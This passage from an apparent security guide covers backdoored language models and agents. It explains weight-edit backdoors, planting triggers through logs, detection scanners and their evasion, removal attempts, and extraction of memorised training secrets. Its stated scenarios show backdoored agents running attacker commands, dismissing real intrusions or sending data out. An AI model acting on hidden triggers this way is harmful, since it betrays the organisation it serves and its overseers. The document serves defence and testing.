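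Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model built for terminal work. They fitted the edit on only 23 recorded examples, and the backdoor activated in at least 98.8 percent of test cases containing the trigger. The backdoor's command never appeared in cases without the trigger. The edit was less effective on Qwen3.6-27B, where changing six neurons gave a success rate of 51.0 percent after fitting on 23 examples and 83.7 percent after fitting on 2,393. Zeng and colleagues' summary describes Qwen and Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT as "equally vulnerable", but their own figures for Qwen do not support this.

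Zeng and colleagues measured these rates on recorded sessions, checking whether the model would predict each token of a harmless test command at the right point. This is easier than getting a live agent to complete an attack, and they leave tests with freely acting agents to future work. The attacker also has to match the format in which a particular agent issues commands, because the software around the model ignores anything else. One edit to Qwen3.6-27B, fitted on several formats, produced the exact command 75 percent of the time for one agent program, 26 percent for another, and 40 percent for a third whose format was not in the training data.

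Benchmarks would probably not have exposed the edit. The clean Qwen model completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and two edited versions each completed 37. With one attempt per task, a gap of four could easily be due to chance, and a buyer would be more likely to blame it on rounding the weights than on sabotage.

The method requires write access to the weights before deployment. A stranger who uploads a converted copy to a hub has that access by default. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists compromised accounts, development pipelines and storage systems among the other ways in, so a company's own models are exposed too. An employee with access to the files could also change them. Signing the weights straight after training and verifying the signature at every start would reveal a later edit, but not one an insider made before signing.

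Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus, Pogorelec reports. However, using it takes less and less skill. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found the central idea on its own in February 2026 while working on the problem at the researchers' direction. In another November study, researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook asked AI agents to plant backdoors in models that read both images and text, including some built for content moderation. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* that the agents edited the weights directly, without training, for under $30 per backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) notes that AI agents can also help find such edits, but they miss some.

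### A backdoored security assistant

Suppose a company builds an investigation assistant on a downloaded model. The assistant reads alerts, searches logs and runs commands to examine suspicious machines. Before the company downloaded the model, an attacker poisoned its training data or edited its weights. The company cannot tell which happened, but the answer would make little difference to its defences.

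An attacker could easily get the trigger to this assistant. Logs record text that outsiders choose, such as the user name in a failed login or the address requested from a web server, so an attacker can write a trigger into them without breaking in. The attacker does not always need to write one, because a trigger can be something the company's logs already contain. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a server name in a tool's output. Removing suspicious strings would not stop that kind of trigger, and removing server names would make the logs useless.

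*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists planning, tool use, stored memory and data theft among the things a backdoor can affect. The agent's permissions limit the damage, as Zeng and colleagues put it, and the number of edited neurons has no bearing on it. If this company's assistant runs under an administrator's account, the attacker's program gets an administrator's access to logs, passwords and other machines. If the assistant can only read copies of logs and draft notes, the same backdoored model writes out a command that nothing executes.

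| What the assistant may do | What a backdoor could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read alerts and draft notes | Dismiss a real intrusion | Analysts recheck a sample of dismissed alerts |
| Search logs and reach the internet | Send the logs to the attacker | A short list of permitted destinations |
| Run commands | Download and run the attacker's program | An isolated machine with no passwords or open internet access |
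| Change accounts or other machines | Disable protection or let the attacker in | A person approves each change |

### Limiting what the assistant can do

The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its task requires. Triage consists mostly of reading, so the assistant can have its own account with read-only access to the relevant logs, instead of using an analyst's. If it sometimes has to disconnect an infected laptop, the company can provide a function that does only that. A general command line would also let the assistant do anything else the account permits.

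Giving an agent only a narrow set of functions makes an attack harder but not impossible. Boisvert and colleagues assume that attackers know which actions an agent can perform, because popular agent software is public. They point out that a backdoor that could not send data out could still delete data or change permissions. A team should therefore consider the worst possible use of each function.

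When an investigation requires running commands, the assistant can run them in a sandbox that the team wipes after each case. The sandbox should hold copies of the files under investigation but no passwords or keys, so that a malicious program has little to steal and cannot easily reach other machines. However, the copied files may be sensitive, and isolating the sandbox from the company's other machines does not stop a program from sending them over the internet.

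Outbound network limits address that gap. By default, the sandbox can contact nothing, and the team adds the few destinations its work requires. In the attacks that Hu and Zeng describe, a short command has to fetch a longer program from the attacker's server, so these limits also interrupt the attacks early. The limits should cover what the assistant can send as well as where. The fake Llama model of November sent stolen passwords to Hugging Face, which many model servers are allowed to reach. Antipov mentions a backdoored model, built by David Kaplan of the company Origin, that passed data out through an ordinary email tool. If the assistant can send email, the team can restrict it to internal addresses.

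Microsoft also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions. The software around the model has to enforce this, because a backdoored model may produce the command even if the prompt tells it to ask first. In Zeng and colleagues' scenario, the attacker controls the weights but not the surrounding software, so a check there still works.

The person approving an action needs to see the exact command, because the model's description of it could be false. Approval requests also have to be few, because an analyst who must approve every log search will soon approve all requests without reading them, including any harmful ones. A team might let the assistant search freely inside the sandbox and ask for approval only when an action would affect a live system or send data out.

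These limits work the same way whether the backdoor came from poisoned data or edited weights, and they also help when an untampered model follows malicious instructions in a log it reads. Hu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues recommend them but do not measure how much damage they would prevent. The team should also record every command, file change and network connection, and keep the record on a system that the assistant cannot alter. After an incident, the team can use it to see what the assistant did and what text it had just read, since that text may be the only clue to the trigger.

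Restricting an assistant's permissions offers little protection when the harm is in its answer. A phishing filter can let one sender's emails through without command-line access, and a triage assistant can close a real alert using only the access its job requires. The company can keep running its conventional detection rules alongside the model and prevent the model from overruling them. Analysts can also recheck a random sample of the alerts the model dismissed, although a backdoor that activates for a single attacker may affect too few alerts for the sample to include one.

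## Testing a downloaded model for hidden behaviour

Tight permissions limit what a backdoor can do, but they do not show whether a model has one. Ordinary tests rarely help, because the team knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off, and a random phrase will almost never match the trigger. On 4 February 2026 Microsoft published a way to narrow the search. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that works from a model's files and tries to reconstruct the trigger without further training.

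### Three signs of a backdoor

The scanner relies on unusual attention to the trigger, a tendency to reproduce the poisoning data, and activation by inexact triggers.

Attention is the set of numbers that determine how strongly each token influences later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens are strongly linked to one another but only weakly linked to the rest of the prompt. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the request. Its answer also becomes more predictable, because the attacker's response replaces the many answers it might otherwise have given.

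Language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean examples. When the models generated text without being asked a question, between 42 and 95 percent of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single random token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Llama 3.1-8B responded at high rates to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that substitute words could activate a backdoor. A scanner can therefore succeed without reconstructing the trigger exactly.

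### How the scanner ranks possible triggers

The scanner first has the model generate 510 texts, varying how much randomness it allows. It removes duplicates, groups similar texts and keeps the fragments that recur in the largest group. It then cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, places each candidate *x* before a few test prompts and calculates

score(*x*) = average over the prompts of (*aA* + *bH* + *cD*).

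*A* is the attention from the prompt to the candidate. *H* measures how unpredictable the answer is, with a penalty for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. *D* measures how likely the model's usual answer remains once the candidate is present. A real trigger should make all three low, so the candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* weight the three measurements.

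In the final test, the scanner places each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates before 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, the scanner instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

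Bullwinkel and colleagues used different constants and a different final test for each of the two kinds of backdoor. A user does not need to know the trigger but must decide what sort of misbehaviour to measure. For example, a security team would have to design its own final test to check whether a triage assistant would dismiss a real intrusion.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. In three of the five fixed-response misses, the scanner picked out part of the planted response instead of the trigger. In the other two, the fragments it kept did not include the trigger.

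None of the 13 clean models raised a false alarm, but 13 are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. The true rate could be as high as about 21 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers very similar. The clean models went through only the test for similar answers, so this result does not apply to the test for insecure code.

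The backdoors were probably easier to find than a careful attacker's would be. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, giving the models many chances to memorise the trigger. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and all the triggers were fixed phrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of its trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses, cannot examine models available only through an online service, and should be part of a wider defence.

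An outside experiment suggests that triggers based on a topic or tone are much harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about a fictional series. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The experiment tested the idea behind the scanner's first step, and the later steps can only find a trigger that the first has brought out.

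In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler search on models with up to 70 billion weights. They added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to a set of prompts and ranked the strings by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. However, they had put the trigger on the list themselves and knew which behaviour to look for. In one model, 97 percent of random strings also produced the behaviour, so ranking first was not evidence that a string was the trigger. They conclude that no method they tried reliably finds every backdoor.

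### Feeding a model its own answers

A team can also test a model without access to its weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, August 2026) introduced a method called self-feeding. The tester starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and uses the model's answer as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The text may drift towards the subjects of the fine-tuning data and eventually contain a trigger.

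Hasan and Hossain planted backdoors in six open-weight models and started 20 chains of prompts on each. Of the 120 chains, 23 exposed a backdoor, a recall of 19.2 percent per prompt, and these covered five of the six models. The same 120 chains produced two false alarms on clean versions of the models, so 23 of 25 alarms were correct, a precision of 92.0 percent. Repeating one prompt ten times, without feeding back the answers, exposed a backdoor in only one of the 120 cases.

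A low success rate per prompt can still give good detection for a whole model, because one success is enough. If each starting prompt independently exposes the backdoor with probability *p*, then *n* prompts will expose it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p*, the chance that a single prompt finds the backdoor, were 19.2 percent for every model, 20 prompts would find it 98.6 percent of the time. The actual result was lower because *p* varies between models. Ten of the 20 prompts worked on Qwen, seven on Mistral, four on Granite, one each on Llama and Phi, and none on Gemma. If *p* is 5 percent, as the results for Llama and Phi suggest, 20 prompts will miss the backdoor 36 percent of the time, and the tester needs 59 prompts for a 95 percent chance of finding it. If the chains never drift to the trigger, more prompts will not help.

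More prompts also create more chances for a false alarm. Both false alarms came from the clean Llama model, which had mentioned surveillance in harmless contexts. Self-feeding flagged five backdoored models and one clean one, a precision of 83 percent when counted by model instead of by prompt. Hasan and Hossain found that stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and kept all five detections, but they chose that cut-off after seeing the results.

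These backdoors were also unusually prominent, making up 80 percent of the fine-tuning examples, so the models had few other responses to drift towards. Hasan and Hossain also knew which malicious responses to search for, whereas a defender would need another way to recognise them, such as checking each answer for commands or requests for passwords.

### Detecting Lazarus edits without a clean copy

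Neither approach suits a Lazarus edit, which probably leaves little poisoned text for the model to reproduce. Zeng and colleagues therefore also built a detector that examines the weights directly and needs no clean copy of the model for comparison.

The detector takes five measurements from neurons in the model's last layer, including whether a neuron's weights are unusually large or small and whether its output strongly favours one token. A small classifier combines the measurements into a probability that someone has edited the model. In a test on 35 edited and 31 clean models, the detector caught 91.4 percent of the edited ones and wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of the clean ones.

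These rates would produce mostly false alarms on a model hub, where altered models are presumably rare. If 10 of 10,000 models contained a Lazarus edit, the detector would flag about 9 of them, along with 969 of the 9,990 clean models. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged models would be altered, so the hub would need a second, more precise test before removing any.

The rates are uncertain. The detector wrongly flagged three of the 31 clean models, so the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 25 percent. All the edited models were variants of three base models, and Zeng and colleagues split them randomly between training and testing. The detector had therefore trained on models closely related to those in its test, much as BigVul's random split let vulnerability detectors train on repairs related to those in their tests. The detector may do worse on an unfamiliar model or a different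 kind of edit.

Zeng and colleagues also asked two AI models to inspect each set of weights for up to two hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified 83 of 114 edited models and wrongly flagged 1 of 103 clean ones, but it never declared a model clean. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 96 of the 103 clean models but also called 47 edited models clean.

| Test | Access needed | Altered models found | Clean models flagged |
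|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed responses | Weights | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Microsoft's scanner, insecure code | Weights | 5 of 6 | Not reported |
| Self-feeding, 20 prompts per model | Prompts and answers | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Detector for Lazarus edits | Weights | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Lazarus edits | Weights | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Lazarus edits | Weights | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 |

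The rows cover different backdoors, so a higher rate in the table does not make one test better than another.

### Comparing a model with its declared base

A detector with access to only one model can only look for unusual neurons, and clean models contain those too. A team that also has the base model can subtract one set of weights from the other and examine only what changed. If the publisher claims to have changed nothing, every difference should be zero. If the publisher claims only to have rounded the weights, the team can repeat the rounding and compare the results.

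A fine-tuned model is harder to check because fine-tuning legitimately changes many weights. Zeng and colleagues note that these changes are usually spread throughout the model, while a Lazarus edit makes large changes to a few neurons. Comparing the model with its base model should therefore reveal such an edit, even if the edited neurons would look ordinary on their own.

A backdoor planted through fine-tuning is spread more widely, so the team has to work out what the changes do. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) compares several ways of doing this. The best method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, finds the main directions of change in each layer, and lists the words that each direction makes the model more likely to produce. If a backdoor made a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear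 near the top of the list. In 11 of 12 settings, the method's first ten words included one that revealed the backdoor.

All 12 settings used the same small Qwen model, and Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to recognise them in the lists. This could be difficult for a security model, because legitimate fine-tuning on incident reports might also promote words like "download" and "credentials". To check for such effects, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and found that two of their apparent detections reflected ordinary fine-tuning.

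An attacker can also hide a backdoor from methods that compare a model with its base. Training the backdoored model to behave like its base on ordinary text hid backdoors from methods that compare outputs or internal activity, and other changes hid them from methods that compare weights. No method withstood both kinds of evasion, so a team should use at least one of each type.

Sometimes there is no suitable base model. A developer's original release, such as Llama or Qwen, has no public predecessor, and a vendor may keep its own base private. A publisher can also name the wrong base. Even the correct base doesn't help find a backdoor that it already contains, because the backdoor is in both models and the subtraction removes it. Fine-tuning a model poisoned during pretraining, as Hu and colleagues did, would create this problem. In these cases, the team must rely on the weaker tests that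 need no reference.

### Whether retraining removes a backdoor

Ordinary safety training failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a more deliberate method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The defender plants a second backdoor, with a known trigger, in the suspect model, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this also disrupts the unknown backdoor.

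In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor erased about 56 percent of the original ones. The rest survived in some form. In some cases, the original trigger began to set off the defender's backdoor instead. When Huang and colleagues then removed the second backdoor, the original attack's success rate fell below 5 percent in 35 of 40 runs. This succeeded in 21 of 22 runs when they trained the model to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they trained it to announce the trigger and refuse the attack.

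Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model contained two to four, planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36 percent of them, although then removing the defender's backdoor cleared 19 of 21. The model's inner layers showed traces of the original trigger even after the harmful behaviour had stopped. If the model still recognises the trigger, later training might revive the behaviour. All the experiments used one model and one set of simulated office and banking tasks, so the rates may differ with other models or tasks.

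Deleting parts of a model is less promising. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the components that calculate attention, which cut the success rate of a backdoor that suppresses refusals from about 21 to 10 percent but also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. When the researchers deleted 90 percent of a model's parts, a backdoor that made answers negative became more active.

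A team that tries to remove a backdoor cannot confirm that it succeeded, because it does not know the trigger. Researchers can measure success because they planted the backdoor themselves. Replacing a suspect copy with the developer's original is usually easier and safer than repairing it. If the original itself is suspect, the team can choose another model.

### An acceptance procedure

Each test can detect only some backdoors, so a security team needs several before it accepts a model. The following procedure draws partly on recommendations from Zeng and colleagues, and the tests' combined detection rate is unknown.

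1. Record the publisher, exact version and declared base model, and verify the files' signatures or checksums.
2. Download the base model from its original developer and compare the two models. Ask the publisher to explain any large change confined to a few neurons.
3. Scan the weights for triggers and Lazarus-type edits. Run self-feeding with at least 20 starting prompts, and preferably about 60.
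4. List strings that an attacker might use to target the organisation, such as its domains, server names and file paths. Run the same cases with and without each string, and compare the model's verdicts and commands.
5. Fine-tune the model, then repeat the scans and the paired cases on the finished version.
6. Deploy it with restricted permissions and monitor its actions.
7. Repeat the tests whenever the model's files change.

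The paired cases in step 4 adapt the search by Hughes and colleagues, which can find a trigger only if it is on the list of words tested. A general list could easily omit the trigger, but an attacker who targets one company may use a name that the company can put on its own list. The test cases should include real intrusions and malicious emails, because a backdoor that makes the model dismiss them would have no visible effect on harmless cases.

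The tests in step 5 are necessary because fine-tuning can bring out a hidden backdoor, as it did for Hu and colleagues. Fine-tuning can even be the trigger, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026). The team should keep the version it downloaded for comparison in case the finished model misbehaves.

Monitoring may catch a backdoor that every test missed. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents with hidden harmful actions, notes that guardrails used while an agent is running don't require access to its weights or training data.

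A team's response to an alarm should depend on the test that raised it. If the scanner reconstructs a phrase that repeatedly makes the model misbehave, the team can reproduce the fault and should reject the model. An odd pattern in the weights is weaker evidence, because many clean models have one too. In that case, the team can ask the publisher about the pattern, run another test or choose a different copy.

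A clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor only for the kinds that the test can detect. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor with a fixed trigger and response, like those in Microsoft's experiments. The scanner missed 5 of 41 such models, so about one in 8,000 of the models that pass would still have a backdoor. If one model in 1,000 instead has a backdoor that responds to a topic, and the scanner cannot detect it, about one in 1,000 of the models that pass would still have it.

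The acceptance record should list the tests, the model versions and the kinds of trigger the team tried, instead of just marking the model "safe". When researchers describe a new kind of backdoor, the team can see which models it has never tested for that backdoor.

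## How fine-tuned models reveal sensitive training data

A base model that passes every backdoor test can still reveal the records a team later trains it on. Training rewards a model for predicting its examples well, and one way to do that is memorization, or storing parts of the examples. This leakage doesn't require tampering, although an attacker can alter a base model in advance so that it leaks more.

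Extraction means recovering memorised examples by querying or inspecting the model. Membership inference is narrower and tests only whether the training data included a particular record. The attacker compares the probability the model assigns to the record with the probability expected for a similar record it hasn't seen, and treats a large gap as a sign that the model was trained on the record. Even this can do harm in security work. If a consultancy trains a model on its clients' breaches, anyone who can confirm that a company's incident report was in the training data learns that the company had a breach.

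Training data extraction works on real systems. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered exact passages of training text, some with contact details, from OpenAI's GPT-2 using only prompts. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues did the same with ChatGPT, as Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues recount in *TRAP* (2026). Both papers concerned pretraining data from the public web. Fine-tuning datasets are smaller and often confidential, and a model usually trains on them several times.

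### Planted secrets and the exposure measure

When a model produces a real phone number, it is hard to tell whether it recalled the number or guessed it. Researchers get around this by planting canaries, which are invented records containing a secret that exists nowhere else. After training, they check whether the model prefers the planted secret to other values it could have had. Carlini and colleagues proposed a score for this in 2019, called exposure:

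exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value).

The rank comes from sorting all possible values by the probability the model assigns them. A nine-digit secret has a billion possible values, so if it ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000), or about 29.9 bits. At rank 1,000, its exposure is about 19.9 bits, and an attacker who tried values in the model's order would need 1,000 attempts to find it. Someone guessing blindly would need about half a billion on average. A number that was not in the training data gets a random rank, so its exposure averages about 1.4 bits.

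Scores from different tests are comparable only if the tests used a similar number of possible values. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) ranked each secret among 6,301 candidates, so a secret ranked first would score the maximum of 12.6 bits. In the nine-digit test, the same score would put the secret at about rank 160,000.

### Names in German hospital letters

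*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, January 2026) examines whether a model memorises names that it never had to write. In one task, which resembles incident triage, the model reads a patient's discharge letter and writes a follow-up plan. The letter contains names, but the researchers masked them in the plan.

The researchers fine-tuned seven open-weight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3.2 1B. Their largest collection of real data was 26,306 letters from the university hospital of the Technical University of Munich. They also used 2,553 pathology reports and about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages. To test a model, they gave it the 50 tokens before a name in a training record and checked whether it continued with that name. The test assumes the attacker already has part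 of the record, such as a redacted copy. In an easier version, they also supplied the name's first letter.

They ran the same tests on the models before fine-tuning, when the models could not have seen the hospital's private letters. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 1B, with the number of different names in brackets. The figures after fine-tuning are averages over five training runs.

| What the test counted | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
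|---|---|---|
| Correct name, no hint | 1 (1) | 0.8 (0.8) |
| Correct name, first letter given | 25 (15) | 45.6 (14.0) |
| Any name from the letters, no hint | 1,940 (719) | 1,562 (1,081) |
| Any name from the letters, first letter given | 9,638 (3,974) | 9,835 (3,640) |

The clearest increase is in the second row, but most of it comes from one unusual run. That run produced 91 correct names, while the other four produced between 29 and 36. The number of different names did not rise. After fine-tuning, the count in this test rose in the four smallest models and fell in the three largest.

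The last two rows count any name that occurs anywhere in the letters, even if the model put it in the wrong place. The untuned model scored thousands of hits, presumably by guessing common German names or repeating a name from the text it was given. In the test without a hint, more elaborate prompts raised the count more than twentyfold. Szep and colleagues take this as a sign that their simpler test underestimates memorization. But with the best of these prompts, the untuned model scored 45,637 hits and the fine-tuned model 46,186, so nearly all of the rise must have a cause other than memorization of the letters.

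The letters contain about 231,000 sensitive items of all kinds. Without a hint, the fine-tuned model reproduced 0.60 percent of them, compared with 0.93 percent for the untuned model. Of the fine-tuned model's 1,378 correct answers, 1,342 were dates, which are often easy to guess from the rest of a letter. On the synthetic financial documents, the extraction rate was 11.3 percent in initial runs, but it was already 10.0 percent before fine-tuning. Those documents reuse stock values such as "John Doe".

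Szep and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made the model assign higher probabilities to the true names. This is limited evidence of memorization, because a model that has only learned how hospital letters are written will also predict their names better than a general model does, including names in letters it has never read. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues make this point about any comparison with a general-purpose model. Comparing names from the training letters with names from unseen letters would separate the two explanations. The hospital study shows that a model can reproduce names that appear only in its inputs, but the extra leakage caused by fine-tuning was small.

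### Repetition in tickets and logs

A team cannot reliably find the risky items in its data by counting how often each one appears. Szep and colleagues compared how often each item occurred in the hospital letters with how often the model produced it. Frequency explained less than 24 percent of the variation (*R*² = 0.237), and an item that appeared 100 more times came out only about five more times. Names in letterheads were among the most frequent items, yet the model memorised them only when the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was ten times higher. The researchers suspect that the surrounding text and an item's usefulness for the task matter more than frequency.

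An *R*² of 0.237 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49, so repetition matters, even though it can't be used to identify which items will leak. Zhao and colleagues found a much stronger effect in October. They mixed 100 canaries, each containing an invented drug name, into 5,000 synthetic patient records, with between 1 and 64 copies of each canary. When given the text before a drug name, the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B model produced the name 16 percent of the time if the data contained one copy of the canary, and 99 percent of the time if it contained 64. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the chance rose from about one in 37,000 to 69 percent.

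Different kinds of repetition in the training data probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Zhao and colleagues copied whole records, so the secret always followed the same text. In the hospital letters, a name can appear in hundreds of different sentences.

Security records contain both kinds of repetition. When staff forward an alert, quote it in replies and paste it into the final report, the training data contain the same passage many times, as in the canary experiment. A user name that appears in varied log entries is closer to the hospital case. Counting occurrences would not distinguish the two, and a count of one would not mean that a password pasted into a ticket is safe, since Qwen reproduced a secret about one time in six after training on a single copy.

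None of these experiments used incident tickets, and they provide little evidence about credentials. The synthetic financial documents included passwords and API keys (the codes that let one program use another), but Szep and colleagues report them only as part of a mixed category, in which correct answers fell from 342 to 295 after fine-tuning. Unlike a name, a long random key can't be guessed, so a model that outputs one has almost certainly memorised it. Anyone who receives the key can use it at once, but a team can also cancel it, which it can't do with a customer's name. Revoking every credential found in the records before training makes any later leak of those credentials harmless.

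### Recalling a record or completing a hint

Some researchers doubt that models leak as much personal information as earlier tests suggested. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) argued that a model often just completes a pattern in the prompt. If the prompt mentions Anna Schmidt and her employer's website, a model can work out her email address without having memorised it.

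The researchers measured the hint as the length of the longest string that the prompt and the answer share, divided by the length of the answer. They tested three older multilingual models in 32 languages on web text from the models' training data. The largest model completed 527 email addresses correctly, or 1.08 percent. The overlap with the prompt averaged 90 percent for those addresses and 50 percent for the ones it got wrong. When the overlap was below half, almost no answers were correct. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. With strong hints, the models also completed addresses that were not in their training data. Eight methods of membership inference scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on a scale where 0.50 is chance.

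The hospital results fit this account well, given how many of the correct answers were dates and how well the untuned model did. But Luo and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, and their objection does not explain some of the leaks that follow it. One example is the leak of drug names that Zhao and colleagues invented. Before fine-tuning, Qwen's chance of producing one was below one in 100 billion, so the prompt contained no useful hint.

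Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, trained a model on invented names, each paired with a random ten-digit number. When they supplied only a name, the model produced the full number 73 percent of the time. For names outside its training data, the rate was effectively zero. To encourage memorization, they trained the model for 50 passes through the data, far more than a careful team would use.

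The wording of the prompt matters even when the information is in the model. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, translated English web passages into four languages and could still extract email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles. Success dropped sharply when the prompts no longer had the original wording, even in English. Translation keeps people's names and web domains, so it does not remove the hints that concern Luo and colleagues. Still, a team that tests for leaks only in English could miss some of them.

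### Training choices that increase memorization

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied which decisions during fine-tuning make memorization worse. They split a dataset in half and trained one model on each half. For every sensitive token, they calculated

advantage = log *p*(token | model that trained on the record) − log *p*(token | model that trained on the other half).

Both models learn how such documents usually look, so the difference between them mostly reflects what one model learned from the particular record. This avoids the weakness of comparing a fine-tuned model with an untuned one.

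They applied this measure and three others to student essays, invented job applications and clinical cases. Training for too long greatly increased memorization. Developers normally watch a model's error on held-out data and stop when it no longer falls. When training continued past that point, memorization kept rising until the model had made about ten times as many passes over the training data, then levelled off. Small datasets and high learning rates also increased memorization. Model size had no consistent effect when training stopped at the right time.

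Models mostly memorised what they could not work out. In one experiment, each job applicant had a number that followed a hidden rule. The model memorised almost none of the numbers when the rule was easy to learn, but it memorised them when the rule was too hard. A password follows no rule that a model could learn, so the model can predict it only by memorising it.

Stopping training when held-out error stops improving protects rare secrets least. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues put 20 unguessable numbers into a set of 2,000 job applications, and the model memorised them far more strongly than when it trained on those 20 examples alone. The ordinary applications kept improving the held-out error, so training continued for several more passes, and each pass showed the model the secrets again. A triage dataset can easily contain a similar mix, with thousands of routine alerts and a few tickets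 into which someone pasted a password. The held-out error would keep improving while the model memorised the passwords.

Training length probably also helps explain why the hospital models leaked so little and the models with ten-digit numbers leaked so much. Szep and colleagues stopped training early, while Segal and colleagues deliberately did not.

### Leaks that appear after later training

A leak test before the final stage of training can give false reassurance. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, August 2026) describes training three models to answer 1,052 factual questions by rewarding correct answers. The questions and answers contained no email addresses or other private information. Cisco used the same broad kind of training to teach Foundation-Sec-8B to reason.

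Before and after this training, the researchers asked the models for 200 email addresses of employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose internal emails are public. They had removed every address that a model could guess from the person's name using a common format. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, gave 31 correct addresses before the training and 74 afterwards. Qwen3.5-397B went from 10 to 27, and Qwen3-8B from 1 to 10.

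The models did not simply start inventing more addresses. The researchers reported no correct guesses for the addresses of 100 fictional employees. They also asked the models to list any Enron addresses they knew, without naming anyone, so no name in the prompt could serve as a hint. DeepSeek listed 50 real addresses before the training and 83 afterwards, and about 82 percent of its listed addresses were genuine both times. It refused as often as before, so a test of refusals would not have revealed the problem.

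The evidence covers one English-language collection and one type of data. Zhang and Mireshghallah also report results from the point in training when each model recalled the most addresses, so the increase looks larger than it would at an arbitrary stopping point. The models had memorised the addresses during pretraining, and the researchers did not test records from an earlier round of fine-tuning. Even so, a team that trains a model on old tickets and later improves its reasoning should repeat its leak tests on the final version.

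### Redaction and deduplication

In the canary experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared several remedies on the same records. The table gives the average exposure of the 100 invented drug names and the share that ranked first among the 6,301 candidates.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5-4B exposure | Ranked first | gpt-oss-20b exposure | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.49 bits | 0% | 1.39 bits | 0% |
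| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.22 bits | 86% | 10.98 bits | 73% |
| Redaction | 12.16 bits | 87% | 10.76 bits | 68% |
| Rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 bits | 12% | 4.46 bits | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 2.21 bits | 5% | 1.71 bits | 1% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 6.94 bits | 24% | 4.03 bits | 6% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 1.74 bits | 0% | 1.56 bits | 0% |

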